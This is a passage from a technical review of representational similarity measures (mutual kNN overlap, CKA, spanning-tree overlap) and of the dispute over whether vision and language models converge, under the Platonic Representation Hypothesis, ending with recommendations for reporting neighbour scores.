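The 1,100 items are again in 100 tight, well-separated clusters of 11, now scattered across a plane. This time we make the second representation by keeping every cluster intact and shuffling the clusters among the 100 positions. Each item's ten nearest neighbours are the other members of its cluster both before and after the shuffle, so the mutual kNN overlap at k = 10 is exactly 1. The information imbalance is at its minimum in both directions. But a cluster of dogs that was next to the wolves may now be next to the lorries, and the old layout of the clusters doesn't help predict the new one.

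Measures that compare items from different clusters do detect the move. Calculation gives an average linear CKA of about 0.02 and a Triplet Similarity Index of 0.51, barely above chance. Neighbour overlap also drops at larger k, to about 0.5 at k = 20, where each neighbour list includes a second cluster, and to 0.17 at k = 110.

A perfect overlap at k = 10 shows only that, within this set of items, both networks give each item the same ten nearest neighbours. The order and distances of those ten could still differ, as could the position of each group relative to the others. Much of the recent argument over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about overlap scores that people have taken to show more than this.

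### A fixed k is a stricter test in a larger dataset

Huh and colleagues measured the overlap on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* keeps these pairs as the queries, the items whose neighbours are compared, and enlarges the gallery, the set that supplies the neighbours. The gallery grows first to a million Wikipedia pairs, then to 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap falls from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. If k stays at 1% of the gallery size, the overlap hardly changes.

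Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1% of the gallery. Out of 15 million, the nearest 1% would be 150,000 items, and the two models have to agree on which ten of those come first. In a small gallery, they can agree simply because it has no closer items. If it contains only two cars, each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour in both models. With a million more items, each model may find a closer but different match. The vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make.

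*From Plato to Aristotle* explains the mechanism using a boundary around each item, at the distance of its kth nearest neighbour. The overlap falls by the share of neighbours that move outside this boundary in the second model. Adding items while k stays fixed moves the boundary inwards, so smaller disagreements between the models are enough to put a neighbour outside it.

Some pairs of networks, however, keep much of their overlap as the gallery grows. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes kept an overlap of about 0.6 at k = 1 up to a million items, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Over the same range, pairs of models that handle the same kind of data lost at most half of their overlap, while the image–text overlap fell by a factor of 50. Choosing the best layers again at each gallery size didn't prevent this fall, and neither did replacing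 the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of about 500 words, although the descriptions raised the scores.

If two networks agreed only on broad groups and ordered the items within each group independently, their neighbour overlap at a fixed k would halve whenever the dataset doubled. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, the median image–text overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the dataset grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, a loss of about a third per doubling. Some agreement therefore extends below the level of broad groups, though it weakens at finer scales.

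The 15-million-image gallery seems to support the same conclusion, since the overlap would have been only about 0.00001 if it had fallen in proportion to n. But most of the matches that remained at that size were near-duplicates, such as slightly different crops of the same picture. The LAION images also come from a different source, so gallery size may not explain all of the last drop in overlap.

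(Relative to chance, the image–text overlap actually rose, from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. *Back into Plato's Cave* gives a figure of 800, which matches the chance level for one million items. Its reply is that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a large multiple of a tiny chance level is no sign of convergence. That is right, although the multiple does show that the two models are related.)

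*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that neighbour overlap still showed a trend with model capability after calibration, and concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. With k = 10 and 1,024 items, "local" meant the nearest 1% of a sparse collection. In the gallery of a million items, the trend disappears at k = 10 and returns at k = 10,000, which is also the nearest 1%. *Back into Plato's Cave* therefore argues that the networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

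The paper's own tests on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, complicate this. They compared image–text scores on RSA, the rank correlation between two sets of distances, with the scores of two vision models. For distances between images of the same class, the image–text score was 77–85% of the vision models' scores. For distances between class averages, it was 0.79 and theirs were at least 0.94, so it reached at most 84% of their level. By this measure, image–text agreement relative to the vision models is about as high for fine detail as for broad categories.

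*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the collapse is at least partly due to a change of scale, and finds that overlaps with the same k/n are comparable across datasets. At a shared k/n, the medians for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10, though those for k = 1 differed by up to 19%. The scores of 0.135 and 0.008 therefore don't contradict each other. But this doesn't establish close agreement, because *Back into Plato's Cave* deliberately used a finer test, and pairs of language models passed it.

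The information imbalance divides ranks by n, so it would behave differently. If each of the ten clusters of 101 items in the earlier example grew tenfold, the overlap at k = 10 would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, but the imbalance would stay at 0.1.

Low overlaps can mislead too. When *Back into Plato's Cave* increased the number of generated images per caption from one to twelve, the overlap at k = 10 dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA hardly moved. An image's nearest neighbours were now the other images made from its own caption, whereas the caption's neighbours were still other captions. The paper rightly treats this as a limitation of the measure, since the models' broad agreement had not changed.

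### Spanning trees and the sizes of distances

Mutual kNN overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. The overlap is local and ignores the sizes of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. If only the overlap keeps its trend after calibration, either difference could be the reason. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates them with a two-by-two design:

| | Which items are linked | Which items are linked, and at what distance |
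|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual kNN overlap | The same overlap, with each shared neighbour weighted by how well its distances match |
| Global | Overlap of minimum spanning trees | The same overlap, with each shared link weighted in the same way |

A minimum spanning tree connects all n items with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. To build one, we go through the pairs of items from closest to farthest and link each pair that no chain of links already connects. The score is the share of links that appear in both trees.

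In the earlier example of five items on a line, the tree in space A is a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e. In space B, where c and d are swapped, it is a–b, b–d, d–c, c–e. Two of the four links match, so the score is 0.5. The chance level is 2/n, which is 0.4 for five items but only 0.002 for 1,024.

The right-hand column uses the same neighbours and links. To remove differences in overall scale, one divides each network's distances by their 90th percentile. A shared link with rescaled distances $D_A$ and $D_B$ then counts as

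$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\ln D_A - \ln D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

instead of 1, and lowering τ makes the test stricter. If the two distances differ by 10%, the link counts as 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* applied all four measures to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. After calibration, every pair scored significantly above chance on both measures in the left-hand column, and both scores generally rose with model size. The paper concludes that networks converge on which items are related at both scales.

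Requiring similar distances lowered the local and global scores at nearly the same rate. At τ = 0.1, the local measure kept 39% of its unweighted score and the global one 35%. At τ = 0.01, each kept about 6%. The trends with model size also flattened, which is more informative than the lower scores, because the weights can't exceed 1 and any mismatch would therefore lower the scores.

That flattening may be partly noise. An overlap of 0.135 among 1,024 items is roughly 1,400 shared neighbours. Keeping 6% of the score leaves a total weight of about 80, which is little to base a trend on. However, the pattern also appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models.

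The spanning tree is less clearly a global measure. The local and global scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs, which *From Plato to Aristotle* explains by the links from each item to its nearest neighbour. Every spanning tree contains these links, because links are considered from shortest to longest and each item is still unconnected when its shortest link is reached. They make up at least half of any tree. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, they made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared. Most of the tree overlap therefore repeats the kNN overlap at k = 1.

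The moved clusters are an extreme case. Each cluster of 11 points contributes ten links, so 1,000 of the tree's 1,099 links are unchanged by the move. The tree overlap is at least 0.91, even though the global layout is completely different.

The remaining links, which join groups of nearest neighbours to one another, are better evidence about global structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that they matched more often than expected by chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer. This supports some global agreement between vision and language models, but whether that agreement is greater in larger models remains unresolved.

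The same paper tested whether the order-preserving distortion described earlier, which lowers CKA but leaves the ranks unchanged, explains how the distances in two networks differ. It fitted curves that predict one network's squared distances from the other's. Allowing any order-preserving curve instead of a straight line explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch. The tolerance of ranks for such distortions is an advantage in theory, but it makes little difference for these vision and language models because the order of their distances differs.

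*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the loss of CKA's trend after calibration to the practice of taking the highest score over all pairs of layers. The chance level of CKA rises with a layer's effective dimension, and the calibration threshold for the maximum depends most on the layers where that level is highest. If larger models contain layers with a higher chance level, the threshold can rise faster than the score. For instance, a small model with a score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10 has a calibrated score of 0.22, while a larger model with a score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20 has a calibrated score of 0.19.

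Calibrating the maximum reversed the CKA trend in the LLaMA family of language models, where the rank correlation with size went from 0.68 to −0.85. It removed most or all of the trend in two other families and left it almost unchanged in a fourth, Pythia (0.93 before, 0.89 after). With fixed layers instead, either in the middle or at the end of the networks, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Some of these families have only three sizes, so the individual trends are weak evidence, but they are enough to leave open whether networks converge globally.

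Debiased CKA should not have this problem because its chance level is zero in every layer, and calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06. The drop from 0.65 to −0.01 in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* conflicts with this and is still unexplained.

### Why some researchers still choose debiased CKA

Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung, two of the researchers who set CKA aside in 2024, have since used its debiased form as their main measure. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked a language model to imagine the scene described by a caption. They compared its internal vectors with a vision model's vectors for the matching image. Averaging the vectors of all 128 generated tokens gave closer agreement than any single token's vector did.

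Ordinary CKA was rejected because its scores are inflated. Adding random noise to the averaged vectors raised the score, although noise can't make the representations more alike. This is probably because noise spreads the data over more dimensions, which raises the score expected by chance.

Some researchers have objected to mutual kNN overlap because it is noisy in small samples and depends on k, the number of neighbours compared. Debiased CKA doesn't require choosing k. Some of their tests used question sets much smaller than the Wikipedia set of 1,024 captions. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 hard science questions, so k = 10 covers the nearest 5% of that set but the nearest 1% of the captions.

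Its noise level is also known in advance. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that the standard deviation of about √2/n, given earlier for unrelated Gaussian data, holds for almost any two representations once the pairs are shuffled. For 198 items, this standard deviation is about 0.007. The spread of chance overlaps is harder to predict because it depends on hubs.

In this study, the choice of measure made little difference to the conclusions. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of turning the generated tokens into one vector, and both measures ranked them identically:

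| Vector taken from the generated tokens | Debiased CKA | Mutual kNN overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Maximum of each unit | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Attention-weighted | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Best single token | 0.29 | 0.09 |

A few directions can still determine the debiased CKA score. *Back into Plato's Cave* compared DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA on ImageNet photographs with 500-word captions. The three leading directions of each model accounted for only about 30% of its variance but 80% of the weight in CKA. Adding the remaining directions to those three lowered RSA from 0.75 to 0.55 but changed CKA by only 0.01.

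Including the smaller directions lowered RSA between pairs of vision models by no more than 0.02, so those directions were more than noise. An image model and a language model can therefore have a high CKA and still disagree substantially in the directions that hold most of the variance.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) mainly measures alignment by neighbour overlap at k = 10, and uses CKA and debiased CKA as checks. The "linear structure" in the title is the idea that a network represents an object roughly as a weighted sum of vectors for its attributes, such as "red" or "metal".

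They tested this with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Here, each object used 32 to 128 of 16,384 features. The sparse versions usually agreed better across networks than the original vectors did, especially when one network processed images and the other text.

Their theory also suggests how networks could share neighbourhoods without sharing a global layout. Suppose all networks assign an object the same attributes but weight them differently. If the attribute vectors are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise, the inner product of two objects depends mainly on how many attributes they share. Objects that share many attributes are then neighbours in every network, although their exact inner products vary between networks.

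This guarantee is fairly coarse. If the weights can differ by a factor of two, each shared attribute can contribute up to four times as much in one case as in another. One object is then certain to be closer than another only if it shares more than four times as many attributes. The theory explains agreement on broad groups well, but it gives little reason to expect that the ten nearest items out of millions will match.

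### What a report of a neighbour score should state

The way a researcher processes the vectors can change the score even when the networks stay the same. A report should therefore first state the distance measure and any centring, clipping or rescaling, in the order applied. Bangachev and colleagues compared 30 representations and found that subtracting the average and then rescaling to length 1 raised the overlap for every pair.

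Clipping can even reverse how similarity changes with model size. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that the overlap at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ language models rose with model size with the clipping and rescaling of Huh and colleagues (rank correlation 0.84), but fell with rescaling alone (−0.92). The correlation for CKA also changed sign, from 0.70 to −1.00.

A report of neighbour agreement should give both k and n, because their ratio determines how fine the comparison is. If the queries are a subset of the gallery, it should give the sizes of both. Ideally, it should also give scores at several values of k, because a single value can't separate agreement on broad groups from agreement on close matches.

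A report of neighbour agreement also needs to name and describe the dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets and found that the CKA between two models could vary considerably across datasets, especially for pairs with intermediate scores. The trends were similar with a narrow kernel, which emphasises nearby items, so neighbour scores probably vary too.

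Duplicates affect neighbour agreement most when k is small, because they occupy the first places in a neighbour list. In the image collections behind *Back into Plato's Cave*, 2,716 Wikipedia images had the caption "coat of arms", and 10,027 LAION images had "Patent Drawing". A language model gives identical captions identical vectors, so the order of these neighbours is arbitrary. The paper removed repeated captions and images with nearly identical digital fingerprints, but some near-duplicates remained. A report should state the rule for removing duplicates and how several captions for one image are treated.

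A report should also state the chance level. If the score is the highest over many pairs of layers, the chance level has to account for that search. Also reporting the score at one or two layers chosen in advance would show whether a trend depends on the search.

A report of information imbalance needs two values, each labelled with the space that supplied the nearest neighbours. The two values differed by a factor of three for the captions and images that Acevedo and colleagues compared.
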